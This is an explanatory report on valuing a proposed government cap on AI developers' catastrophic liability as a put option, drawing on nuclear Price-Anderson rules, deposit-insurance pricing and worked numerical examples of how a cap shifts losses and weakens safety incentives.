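# Valuing a government cap on AI developer liability as a put option

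## Liability caps, public layers and the proposals for AI

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total a company must pay for one event or in one period. Governments have granted caps to industries whose rare accidents could cost more than any firm or insurer can cover, most notably nuclear power. Lawyers, insurers and think tanks have proposed similar arrangements for the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A cap is valuable to the company that holds it even if no accident ever happens. Financial economists price such promises as options, which are contracts that pay only if some uncertain quantity crosses a fixed level. Applying this method to AI requires knowing who pays what as a loss grows, and which of the proposed arrangements are law.

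### Owing more than one has

Third parties, meaning people who never did business with a company, can sue it for damages if its product injures them. Usually they must show negligence, meaning that the company took less care than it should have. For some dangerous activities the law applies strict liability instead, and the company pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. How these rules apply to AI is unsettled. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but Eastland (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that courts have few precedents for deciding whether the developer that trained the model or the customer that deployed it should pay when an AI agent does damage.

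A company is judgment-proof when it owes more than it can pay, because victims cannot collect the excess whatever a court decides. OpenAI's insurance reportedly stops at roughly $300 million, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If a developer has that much insurance and $2 billion in assets, and its model causes $50 billion of damage, the victims collect at most $2.3 billion and bear the other $47.7 billion themselves. The owners would lose their whole stake even if the damage were only $5 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives them no reason to spend money on reducing it from $50 billion to $5 billion.

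Insurers handle big losses by slicing them. The insured company pays the first slice itself, and this is its retention. Above the retention come layers. Each has an attachment point, the size of loss at which it starts to pay, and a limit, the most it will pay. For a loss *L*, an attachment point *a* and a limit *m*, the layer pays

min(max(*L* − *a*, 0), *m*).

A $40 million layer that attaches at $10 million pays nothing on a $7 million loss, $25 million on a $35 million loss and $40 million on any loss of $50 million or more. Another insurer can sell a layer that attaches at $50 million, and so on until no insurer will sell more.

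A public layer is the part of a loss that the government pays, above the shares paid by the developer and insurers. People often confuse it with a liability cap, which only limits how much the developer must pay. Without a public layer above the cap, victims bear the rest of the loss.

### Puts, calls and strikes

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price. Suppose a shop sells a phone and promises to buy it back within a year for $500. If used phones then sell for $350, the promise is worth $150 to the owner. If they sell for $600, the owner sells elsewhere and the promise costs the shop nothing.

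A call option pays its holder the amount by which something's value exceeds a fixed level. A family that pays a landowner for the right to buy a plot at $100,000 at any time this year holds a call. If the plot's price rises to $130,000, the family gains $30,000 by using that right.

The fixed level is the strike, which is $500 for the phone and $100,000 for the plot. In insurance, the deductible is the strike. A car policy with a $1,000 deductible pays the part of a repair bill above $1,000. An insurer would also recognise the deductible as an attachment point.

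### The nuclear model

Most proposals for an AI liability cap start from the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed it in 1957 to draw private firms into nuclear power by limiting their liability for accidents, and to ensure that money would be available to compensate the public.

The owner of a large reactor (above 100 megawatts) first buys $500 million of private liability insurance. The federal regulation, as reproduced on eCFR, sets that amount for each reactor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says in *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that owners buy it for each site, regardless of the number of reactors.

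The next layer is an industry pool that is not funded in advance. If claims from an accident exceed $500 million, the owners of all large reactors, including those with no connection to the accident, pay equal shares of the excess, which insurers call retrospective premiums. The Congressional Research Service (2025) put the maximum at about $158.0 million per reactor, or about $15.0 billion across the 95 reactors in the scheme. The Act also allows a surcharge of up to 5 percent. Adding that and the $500 million of primary cover brings the total to a little above $16 billion. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, from June 2024, gives about $16.1 billion per accident, a figure that changes with inflation and the number of reactors.

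In documents for licence renewals, plant operators estimated the off-site economic cost of a severe accident at between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion, according to figures the NRC compiled for Congress in 2021. With the Society's total, the layers divide the lowest and highest estimates as follows.

| Layer | Attachment point | Limit | $6.05 billion accident | $56.8 billion accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
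| Private insurance for the site | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | $0.5 billion | $15.6 billion | $5.55 billion | $15.6 billion |
| Above the cap | $16.1 billion | none | $0 | $40.7 billion |

In the smaller accident, each of the 95 reactors would owe about $58 million. In the larger one, no one is assigned to pay $40.7 billion of the damage. The Fukushima accident of 2011 caused more than $200 billion of damage, although the American Nuclear Society does not expect an accident on that scale in the United States.

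For losses above the cap, Congress has directed itself to review the accident and take any action needed to protect the public, including appropriating funds. This commits Congress to act but does not oblige the Treasury to pay, and Congress could vote for full, partial or no compensation. The Price-Anderson Act therefore gives commercial power reactors no federal guarantee. Under the same Act, however, the Department of Energy indemnifies its contractors for up to $16.6 billion, and the NRC indemnifies reactors below 100 megawatts for up to $500 million. A call for a "Price-Anderson for AI" could mean either arrangement, but only the second would oblige the government to pay for losses.

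The Act also makes it simpler to decide whom to sue. Claimants can sue the plant operator, whose cover also protects the firms that designed, built or supplied the plant. One federal court hears all the claims.

The nuclear insurance pools paid about $522 million in total between 1957 and 2018, and no claim has ever reached the industry layer. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers a little over $70 million through 1997, including $28 million in expenses. Economists valuing the nuclear cap therefore have no losses above it to count, which is one reason their estimates of the subsidy differ so much.

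### Caps and backstops for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) contains the closest adaptation of the nuclear scheme to AI. It proposes a special regime for Critical AI Occurrences, which are events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. Liability for these events would be strict, exclusive (only the developer would be liable to third parties) and capped, with compulsory insurance below the cap.

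Trout argues that a cap need not make developers careless. In practice, a developer's liability is already limited to what it can pay. A cap set well above that amount takes little from victims, and compulsory insurance adds money to compensate them. Without a cap, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be prohibitive. Trout also expects safety spending to respond weakly to very large liabilities, so raising the cap far beyond, for example, $200 billion would make developers do less business without making them more careful.

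That last step is a conjecture, since the paper does not measure how safety spending responds to the size of a cap and uses $200 billion only as an example. The solvency argument also depends on the developer having less money than the cap. If a company grows until it could pay $500 billion, a $200 billion cap begins to reduce what victims can recover. Trout looks to government reinsurance or indemnity for losses that no insurer could take on, and has proposed elsewhere that developers pay a fee for it based on expert surveys.

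Two years later Trout, by then at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), led a much larger group that wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The group includes staff of insurers such as QBE and Generali and researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, though being listed as an author does not imply agreement with every claim. They think insurers could offer explicit AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry builds shared data, standards and catastrophe models. They do not expect ordinary insurance to cover the worst cases: biological or nuclear weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and loss of control over an AI system. For those they suggest a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds (whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens), special liability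 regimes, and government backstops. They also worry about the wider economy. In their worst case, a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of output if insurers withdrew cover in response. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it has a commercial interest in these proposals.

CSIS wants Congress to "prepare—but stage" a layered federal backstop for correlated losses that private insurers cannot absorb. Losses are correlated because the market is concentrated on a few models, so one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once from otherwise unrelated businesses. CSIS also recommends that the government build a database of AI incidents. It treats the database as a prerequisite for its other recommendations, because insurers lack the data on frequency and severity they need to set prices.

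The paper likens the backstop to both Price-Anderson and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), but the two work differently. Under TRIA, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury must reimburse insurers for a set share of their losses above certain thresholds. The cost of a similar public layer for AI could in principle be estimated. A layer modeled on Price-Anderson's rules for commercial reactors would instead leave the top portion of the loss to a later vote in Congress.

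### Safe harbours

A safe harbour frees a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. For a developer that meets them, it works as a cap at or near zero, even though the law states no dollar figure.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies. Developers that meet these bodies' heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models. On that wording, the protection would not cover harm that a model causes without misuse. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill, as PYMNTS described it, would limit immunity to the use of AI by licensed professionals, such as physicians and engineers, and to developers that publish a model card and key design specifications.

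Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), reaches furthest into catastrophic harm of the proposals for AI. Senator Bill Cunningham filed it in the state senate on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI backed it, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), which draws on a Wired article. The bill covers "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before release, and had published a transparency report.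 The publication duties do not apply if the developer foresees no material difference in capability or risk from a model it has already evaluated.

Read literally, the bill gives no protection to a developer whose model causes $900 million of property damage with few casualties, so the developer faces ordinary liability for the whole sum. At $1 billion the harm becomes critical and the liability drops to zero. Under an ordinary $1 billion cap, the developer would still pay $1 billion on every larger loss. The shield's value to a developer also depends on how readily courts would find recklessness, a question that does not arise with a plain dollar limit.

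In April, experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) record shows three changes to the bill's committee deadline and no vote. It also shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. In July the legislation tracker BillTrack50 still listed that return to committee as the last action.

### Law and proposals in December 2026

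Price-Anderson's indemnity authority runs to the end of 2065, but at the start of December 2026 Congress had enacted no cap on AI developers' liability for catastrophes and no public layer above it. Many of the lawmakers and advocates working on the question want more liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, reported in October (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced a bill to bring AI under product liability law, according to Hawley's office. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model bill in July that would make frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm from their models. It would also hold those who release model weights responsible for foreseeable downstream catastrophes for five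 years.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and will control them from January. They are preparing AI bills whose subjects include company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which relays Reuters. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain with a Republican in the White House.

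A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October sets a threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or severely injured. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, this is the level of danger at which the government could seek to halt a model. The threshold does not limit what a developer would owe.

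## Why a cap on liability is a put option

The method for valuing this kind of promise comes from banking. A government that insures deposits promises to pay a bank's customers if the bank cannot. In *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, Robert Merton (1977) showed that this promise is a put option on the bank's assets, and he priced it with a formula that traders already used for options on shares. A cap on an AI developer's liability also pays its holder what a put would pay, but the formula does not give the cap's price before an accident.

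### Merton's guarantee

Suppose a bank must repay its depositors $100 million in a year, and the government has guaranteed the deposits. If the bank's assets are then worth $120 million, the bank repays everyone and the government owes nothing. If they are worth $70 million, the government pays the depositors $100 million, takes over the assets and loses $30 million. If *D* is the debt and *A* is the value of the assets on the day the debt falls due, the guarantor loses max(*D* − *A*, 0). Like Merton's model, the one in *Contingent Claim Analysis of Risk-Based Capital Standards for Banks* (1992), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, makes the simplifying assumption that supervisors check whether the bank is solvent only on that date.

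The seller of a put on the bank's assets with a strike of $100 million would lose the same amounts. *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries* (McCulloch, 1978) describes deposit insurance as such a put, giving the bank the right to sell its assets to the insurer at a price set by its debts.

Merton priced that right with the Black-Scholes formula, which Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973. For a firm that pays no dividends, and in the notation of Miller (2024), in *How Much Would It Cost to Guarantee Debt*, the guarantee is worth

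*P* = *D* e^(−*rT*) *N*(−*d*₂) − *A* *N*(−*d*₁),

where *d*₁ = [ln(*A*/*D*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*) and *d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*√*T*.

- *A* is the market value of the firm's assets today, and *D* is the debt it must repay.
- *T* is the number of years until the debt falls due, and *r* is the yearly interest rate on a riskless loan. Multiplying by e^(−*rT*) turns money due at that date into its value today.
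- *σ* is the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly rate of return.
- *N*(*x*) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *x*.

The first term is the debt the guarantor would pay, weighted by the probability of default. The second subtracts the assets the guarantor would recover. The probabilities are those that would hold if investors wanted no reward for bearing risk, so they are not forecasts.

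Suppose a firm's assets are worth 1.1 times the present value of its debts, and volatility over the whole term, *σ*√*T*, is 20 percent. Then *d*₁ is 0.577 and *d*₂ is 0.377, and the guarantee is worth 0.353 − 1.1 × 0.282, or about 4.3 cents per dollar of the debt's present value. If volatility is 40 percent, the guarantee is worth 0.485 − 1.1 × 0.331, or about 12 cents. The firm is equally solvent today in both cases, but doubling the volatility nearly triples the value of the guarantee, because the guarantor bears part of the loss in bad outcomes and gets nothing from good ones.

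Miller used this method to estimate, for each quarter from 1971 to 2022, the cost of guaranteeing the debts of every listed US corporation for which he had data. The median estimate was $6.02 billion and the mean was $29.8 billion. The highest, for the first quarter of 2009, was $983 billion, or 6.6 percent of that year's output. A guarantee can therefore look cheap in most years and become very expensive in a few. Nobody observes the market value or volatility of a firm's assets directly, so Miller inferred both from share prices, which is possible because a share is a call option on the firm's assets with the debt as its strike price.

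### From debts to damages

An accident can turn a healthy developer into a debtor overnight. Write *A* for the developer's assets, *L* for the loss it causes and *K* for the cap. Begin with an artificial case in which the owners must pay every dollar of damage, out of their own pockets if the company runs dry. Without a cap they end up with *A* − *L*. With a cap they end up with *A* − min(*L*, *K*). The cap has improved their position by

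[*A* − min(*L*, *K*)] − [*A* − *L*] = *L* − min(*L*, *K*) = max(*L* − *K*, 0).

This is the payoff of a call on the loss with its strike at the cap. An insurer would find the call the more natural description, since the payoff has the form of a layer that attaches at *K* and has no limit.

The same payment, a call on the loss, is also a put on the developer's net worth after the accident, *A* − *L*. The put gives the owners the right to sell that net worth for *A* − *K*, so it pays them max((*A* − *K*) − (*A* − *L*), 0), which simplifies to max(*L* − *K*, 0).

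Suppose the developer's assets are $800 billion, the cap is $20 billion and the loss is $5 trillion. As a call on the loss, the cap pays $5 trillion minus $20 billion, or $4.98 trillion. As a put, it has a strike of $780 billion on a net worth that has fallen to minus $4.2 trillion, so it also pays $4.98 trillion.

### The option that shareholders already hold

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they have put into a company, but they do not owe its remaining debts. Without a cap, the developer in the example would pay out its $800 billion, and the other $4.2 trillion would go unpaid. With the cap, it would pay only $20 billion, so the cap saves the owners $780 billion.

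Limited liability is the kind of option Merton analyzed. In his model of a bank, the debt stays fixed while the value of the assets varies. In a catastrophe, the developer already has the assets and the debt appears suddenly, but the creditors' shortfall has the same form, max(*L* − *A*, 0). Merton pointed out in his Nobel lecture (reprinted in Lim, Lo and colleagues, *The Derivatives Sourcebook*, 2006) that anyone who lends to a borrower who might default is also issuing a loan guarantee. Lenders can charge for that guarantee through the interest rate, but accident victims can't, because they never chose to lend to the developer.

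The cap's own contribution is what remains after taking out the option that the owners already had:

max(*L* − *K*, 0) − max(*L* − *A*, 0).

When the cap is lower than the assets, this equals min(max(*L* − *K*, 0), *A* − *K*), the formula for an insurance layer that attaches at *K* and has a limit of *A* − *K*. *Limiting Limited Liability* (Dari-Mattiacci, 2006) models a capped firm in the same way. After an accident, the firm pays the cap or its remaining assets, whichever is smaller. The table applies the rule to losses of different sizes, in billions of dollars.

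| Loss | Developer pays without the cap | Developer pays with the cap | Gain from the cap | Unpaid even without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 800 | 800 | 20 | 780 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 800 | 20 | 780 | 4,200 |

The gain from the cap stops growing once the loss passes $800 billion, so the rule that more volatility makes a guarantee more valuable does not hold here. In an example with invented odds, one developer has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $500 billion loss, and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 trillion loss. The expected loss is $5 billion a year in both cases. The cap saves the first company's owners $480 billion if the accident happens, or $4.8 billion a year on average. It saves the second company's owners $780 billion if the accident happens, but only $0.78 billion a year on average. The cap is worth about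 a sixth as much to the second company's owners, although that company's risk is at least as bad for everyone else.

A cap higher than the company's assets adds nothing to limited liability. Trout proposes a cap of this kind. If the cap in the example were $900 billion, a $5 trillion loss would cost the company $800 billion with or without the cap. The size of *A* therefore matters as much as the size of the cap. The $800 billion used here is generous, because a company whose model had just done trillions of dollars of damage would probably be worth far less than before.

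A safe harbour has a different payoff. Under the Illinois bill, a qualifying developer's gain would jump from zero to $1 billion when property damage reached $1 billion, then rise with the loss until it equalled *A*. Any cap above zero would save the developer less in the same event.

### Who has written the option

The seller of an option is called its writer, and the writer loses what the holder gains. Likewise, someone must bear the $780 billion that a developer saves, and the law determines who. The next table shows how each group's position changes for the $5 trillion loss, in billions of dollars, compared with having no cap or public money.

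| Arrangement | Developer's owners | Victims | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20, no public layer | +780 | −780 | 0 |
| Cap of 20, public layer of 500 above it | +780 | −280 | −500 |
| Cap of 20, public layer without limit | +780 | +4,200 | −4,980 |

Under a bare cap, the victims have written the option, since they collect $20 billion instead of the $800 billion they would have collected without the cap. With a public layer of $500 billion, taxpayers take over most of the cost, but the victims still collect less than they would have with no law. An unlimited layer compensates the victims in full. The developer's owners gain $780 billion in all three cases. Counting the whole $4.98 trillion of public money under the unlimited layer as a subsidy to the developer would overstate the subsidy more than sixfold, because $4.2 trillion of that money covers losses that would otherwise have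 gone uncompensated.

The government could also provide the public layer without the cap. If it paid every victim and then recovered what it could from the developer, the company would still lose its $800 billion, and its owners would gain nothing from the public money when the accident happened.

In his lecture, Merton said that governments are almost surely the largest issuers of guarantees, and that US law requires the Office of Management and Budget to value them. A bare cap commits no public money, so its cost would be easy to leave out of government accounts even though victims bear it.

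Trout and colleagues count the government as the third tier of the Price-Anderson Act, the US nuclear liability law, and suggest a comparable structure for AI. But the Act leaves compensation above the commercial cap to a later vote in Congress. Until that vote, the victims are the writers of the put, and an appropriation would pass some or all of the cost to taxpayers. An AI law that copied this arrangement would also leave it unclear who the writer is.

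Trout and colleagues also note that a government that commits itself in advance can ask for something in return. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes requiring developers to buy a government indemnity for a fee that rises with their estimated risk. The fee would reduce the subsidy without changing the payment after a catastrophe, and a fee equal to the option's full value would remove the subsidy. The government would then be selling insurance, and the dispute would shift to whether it had set the right price.

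### Why the Black-Scholes price does not carry over

The payoffs so far follow from arithmetic, so they hold for every loss, however likely it is and whether or not anyone trades it. This is the part of Merton's result that carries over to a liability cap. Pricing the option in advance requires more than arithmetic. Black and Scholes priced options on shares by showing how a trader could cancel the risk.

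In an example from the San Francisco Fed's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998), a trader holds three shares at $20 each and ten puts. Together they will be worth $75 at the end of the period whether the share price rises or falls. This would happen if the share price ended at either $25 or $15 and the puts had a strike price of $18. At $25 the shares are worth $75 and the puts nothing, while at $15 the shares are worth $45 and the puts $30. Because the $75 is certain, it is worth $71.43 today at 5 percent interest. The shares account for $60 of that, so the ten puts must be worth $11.43, or $1.14 each. At any other price, somebody could make money without taking a risk.

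This calculation does not depend on how likely the share is to rise, so a trader who expects it to soar and one who expects it to crash must accept the same price for the put. Merton showed that if people could trade continuously and at no cost, a constantly adjusted holding of the share and a safe asset would reproduce the option's payoff exactly. In this theory, investors have to agree on the share's volatility but may disagree on its expected return. This suits a public valuation well, because no expert has to forecast that return.

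Pricing an option by hedging it fails for AI catastrophes because nobody can buy or sell the loss. Without a hedge, the price depends on the probability of the loss, which is the number forecasters disagree on most. That leaves the older insurance method, which multiplies each possible payment by its probability and adds a charge for bearing the risk.

Merton thought the formula could still be used when the underlying asset does not trade. The assets of a bank or a private company do not trade either, and people routinely use option models to value their guarantees. In his lecture, he proposed hedging with the portfolio of traded assets that most closely tracks the untraded one. If the correlation between the two is *ρ*, a fraction 1 − *ρ*² of the asset's variance is left unhedged. That is 19 percent at a correlation of 0.9 and 99 percent at 0.1. The Black-Scholes price can still hold if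 the unhedged part is unrelated to the rest of the market and investors can diversify it away by holding many such risks. Merton expected this to be true in most applications, since the unhedged part is usually specific to one firm or project.

For a guarantee on an ordinary private company, that is a reasonable defence. But a $5 trillion loss would pull down shares, bonds and the insurers themselves at the same time, and investors would want payment for bearing that risk. Merton allowed that the result can fail when a new security covers a risk that a large enough group of investors could not otherwise cover. His example of a market that overcomes such problems is life insurance, where pooling many policyholders brings the price down towards the expected cost. This works because one person's death rarely causes another's. Pooling would help far less with a handful of AI developers selling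 similar models to the same customers.

Losses also arrive in jumps. The Black-Scholes argument assumes that prices move continuously, so that a trader can keep adjusting. Merton acknowledged in the lecture that jumps make exact replication impossible, and that economists must then rely on a theory of how investors price risk. Maude and Perraudin (1995), in *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the United Kingdom*, observe that if regulators in Merton's model could watch a bank's assets continuously and at no cost, they could close it the moment its net worth reached zero, and the guarantee would be worth nothing. The guarantee has value in that model only because a bank can become insolvent between audits. McCulloch let the value of the bank's assets jump, and found that the bank could become deeply insolvent before even regulators who watched it constantly had time to act. He also warned that the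 bell-shaped distribution behind Merton's price would greatly underestimate the chance of a sudden large change, and therefore the fair price of the insurance. An AI catastrophe could similarly raise the developer's liability from nothing to trillions of dollars without any intermediate stage at which a supervisor could have seen the company approaching insolvency.

Finally, an AI developer can affect the chance that its option pays, whereas someone who owns a put on a large company's shares can do little to make the price fall. The developer decides how much to test a model, what safeguards to build and when to release it. Economists saw this problem early on in deposit insurance. If a guarantee is worth 4.3 cents per dollar of debt at 20 percent volatility and 12 cents at 40 percent, and the bank pays the same premium for both, the bank has a reason to take more risk. Ritchken, Thomson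 and Popova (1995), in *The Changing Role of Banks and the Changing Value of Deposit Guarantees*, modelled a bank that lends to firms and found that, with interest rates fixed, it would get the most from its guarantee by making long-term loans to the most indebted borrowers. They also found that the reward for extra risk is smaller than earlier models had implied, because a loan never repays more than its principal and interest.

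A developer has no such brake, because its profit from a successful model has no such ceiling. The cap also gives it a different incentive. The developer does not want a catastrophe, since it would still lose the first $20 billion, but the cap removes its financial reason to limit the damage beyond that point, and it may save money by taking less care. Merton's simple formula treats volatility as a fixed input, but the probability of an AI catastrophe depends partly on what the developer does once it has the cap. A valuation therefore has to estimate how the developer would behave with and without the cap.

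## What the developer would have paid and done without the cap

The subsidy from a cap is the difference between what happens with the cap and what would have happened without it, which economists call the baseline. Nobody can observe the baseline once the law is in force, so anyone who values a cap has to make assumptions about it. Without the cap, the developer might have paid for all the harm it caused, gone bankrupt, won in court, been rescued by the government, or closed before any accident happened. The estimated subsidy depends on which of these outcomes is assumed.

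### Three amounts

The cost of a cap can mean how much the developer gains, how much the Treasury should expect to pay, or how much of the loss stays with the victims. Suppose again that a developer has $800 billion in assets, a cap of $20 billion and a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion loss. The government pays up to $500 billion of the loss above the cap. The table gives the three amounts in billions of dollars.

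| Amount | If the accident happens | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain from the cap | 780 | 0.78 |
| Treasury's bill | 500 | 0.50 |
| Loss that stays with victims | 4,480 | 4.48 |

The cap accounts for only $280 billion of the victims' loss, or $0.28 billion a year, because limited liability would have left them to bear the other $4.2 trillion anyway.

A larger public layer would cost the Treasury more and reduce the victims' loss, but it would not change the owners' gain. The Treasury can even make money. Trout and colleagues note that the Price-Anderson system has earned the US government modest net revenue. That revenue does not measure what the nuclear cap is worth to plant owners.

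### The baseline inside the usual formula

The usual estimate of the subsidy multiplies the yearly chance of an accident, *p*, by the part of the loss, *L*, above the cap, *K*, which gives *p* × (*L* − *K*). Horst (2006) objected in a doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, that this formula relies on an unstated baseline that few people would defend. It is correct only if, without the cap, the firm would have paid for all the damage, stayed in business and taken the same care.

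The usual formula, which ignores bankruptcy, values the cap at $4.98 billion a year for the developer in the table. Accounting for bankruptcy alone reduces that to $0.78 billion. Horst complained that most earlier valuations of the nuclear cap had ignored ordinary bankruptcy rules.

Horst's alternative starts from the decisions of a nuclear plant's owner. The plant earns a fixed net revenue if it runs. The owner chooses how much to spend on safety, and more spending makes an accident less likely, with diminishing returns. After an accident, the owner pays the damage or the limit on its liability, whichever is smaller. An owner that expects to lose money closes the plant. The model assumes that an accident at a given plant can cause only one amount of damage, which the owner knows. Horst called this assumption troubling.

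To find the developer's gain in this model, let *A* be what it would have to pay after an accident without the cap. Let *x*₀ and *p*₀ be its safety spending and yearly risk without the cap, and *x*₁ and *p*₁ the same quantities with it. The developer's yearly cost falls from *x*₀ + *p*₀*A* to *x*₁ + *p*₁*K*, so its gain is

(*x*₀ − *x*₁) + *p*₁(*A* − *K*) − (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*A*.

The first term is the money the developer saves on safety. The middle term is the usual formula at the capped risk, adjusted for bankruptcy. The last term corrects the usual formula, which applies the higher risk to the baseline too, as if the developer would have been just as careless while facing full liability.

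Equation 2.22 in the dissertation has all these signs reversed. The owner cannot lose from a cap if nothing else changes, though Horst describes the net effect on profit as ambiguous. It could keep its old safety spending and still save *p*₀(*A* − *K*), so it gains at least that much. It gains at most *p*₁(*A* − *K*), because without the cap it could have chosen the lower spending and paid only that much more than it pays now. The gain therefore lies between the values the usual formula gives at the uncapped risk and at the capped risk.

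### A worked case

As an invented example, suppose that an accident would cost $800 billion, that the developer could pay all of it, and that a safety measure costing $3 billion a year cuts the yearly risk of an accident from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The table shows the developer's expected yearly cost in billions of dollars.

| Developer's choice | No cap | Cap of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the safety measure | 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 0.1 = 3.1 |
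| Do without it | 8 | 0.2 |

Without the cap, the developer buys the safety measure because its expected costs are $7 billion a year with the measure and $8 billion without it. With the cap, it doesn't buy the measure, which would reduce its expected damages by only $0.1 billion a year. Its expected costs are then $0.2 billion a year, so it gains $6.8 billion a year from the cap. That gain is the $3 billion saved on safety plus the $7.8 billion from the usual formula, minus the $4 billion correction.

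An analyst using the usual formula would underestimate or overestimate this figure, depending on when they measured the risk. Before the law passes, the observed risk is 0.5 percent and the formula gives $3.9 billion. After the developer has adjusted to the law, the risk is 1 percent and the formula gives $7.8 billion.

Victims would have recovered everything without the cap, but now bear an expected $7.8 billion a year in losses, $1 billion more than the owners gain. That $1 billion is waste, because the developer saves $3 billion on safety but raises the expected damage by $4 billion. If the government promised to pay everything above the cap, the expected $7.8 billion bill would fall on the Treasury, and a budget office that estimated it from the risk before the law would set aside half of what it needed.

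### Small subsidies and large ones

The safety measure lowers the yearly risk of an accident by half a percentage point, so it is worth 0.5 percent of what the developer would have to pay after one. Because the measure costs $3 billion, the developer will buy it only if it expects that it would owe more than $600 billion after an accident. A cap of $590 billion would stop the purchase, even though it removes only about a quarter of the liability.

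The next table varies the cap and the price of the measure, still for an $800 billion loss. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Case | Yearly risk without the cap | Yearly risk with the cap | Developer's yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20, measure costs 3 | 0.5% | 1% | 6.8 |
| Cap of 590, measure costs 3 | 0.5% | 1% | 1.1 |
| Cap of 20, measure costs 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.9 |
| Cap of 20, measure costs 5 | 1% | 1% | 7.8 |
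| Cap of 20, a regulator requires the measure at 3 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 3.9 |

The risk doubles in the table's row with the smallest subsidy and doesn't change in the row with the largest. In that last row, the measure was too expensive to buy even under full liability, so the developer keeps the money. The developer still buys the cheap measure under a low cap because it costs less than the $0.1 billion it saves. When a regulator requires the measure either way, the usual formula is exactly right. Horst found the same for plants bound by a regulator's minimum standard both with and without the cap.

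A cap's effect on safety therefore depends on how many safety measures it makes unprofitable. With an $800 billion loss and a $20 billion cap, a developer drops the measures that cost between 2.5 and 100 percent of the expected damage they would prevent. With a $200 billion cap, it drops those that cost between 25 and 100 percent. Trout's conjecture that safety spending responds weakly to very large liabilities amounts to a claim that few measures fall in the 25 to 100 percent range.

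The evidence from other industries is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental accidents with strong evidence that firms take too little care when they could not pay for the harm. Horst reports that the economists Dubin and Rothwell looked for faster safety improvements at nuclear plants near large populations, where an accident would do the most damage, and did not find them. Horst suggests that the liability cap may have weakened the owners' incentives, but also that regulators have trouble fitting their rules to each site, and the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

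Trout thinks other pressures matter more to frontier AI developers than the size of the liability. The companies are racing for market share, and they may fail by falling behind long before they fail through an accident. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for a major accident. That guess concerns only two people, but if it is right, these developers resemble the case in the row with the $5 billion measure. A cap would give them a large subsidy and make them hardly less careful, because the threat of liability had done little to make them careful.

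However, Trout describes a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which owners may take more care than a firm that could pay in full, because they fear that an accident would bankrupt the company and end their future profits. A cap low enough for the company to survive would remove that fear as well as the debt above the cap. Comparing only the damages the developer would pay with and without a cap therefore understates the effect a cap can have.

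### A developer that would close

The analysis so far assumes that the developer stays in business whatever it owes. Suppose instead that it earns only $5 billion a year before paying for safety or accidents. Without the cap, its cheapest choice costs $7 billion a year, so it would lose $2 billion a year and close. With the cap, it earns $4.8 billion a year after these costs, and all of that is a gain because it would otherwise earn nothing.

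This is Horst's most useful correction for very large losses. If the possible damage were $8 trillion and the developer could somehow pay it, the usual formula would put the subsidy at $79.8 billion a year. The developer would still gain only $4.8 billion, because without the cap it would have closed long before its expected liability reached that size. Even for the $800 billion loss, the usual formula overstates the gain by $3 billion, which is what the developer would lose each year if it were forced to stay open without the cap and without buying the safety measure.

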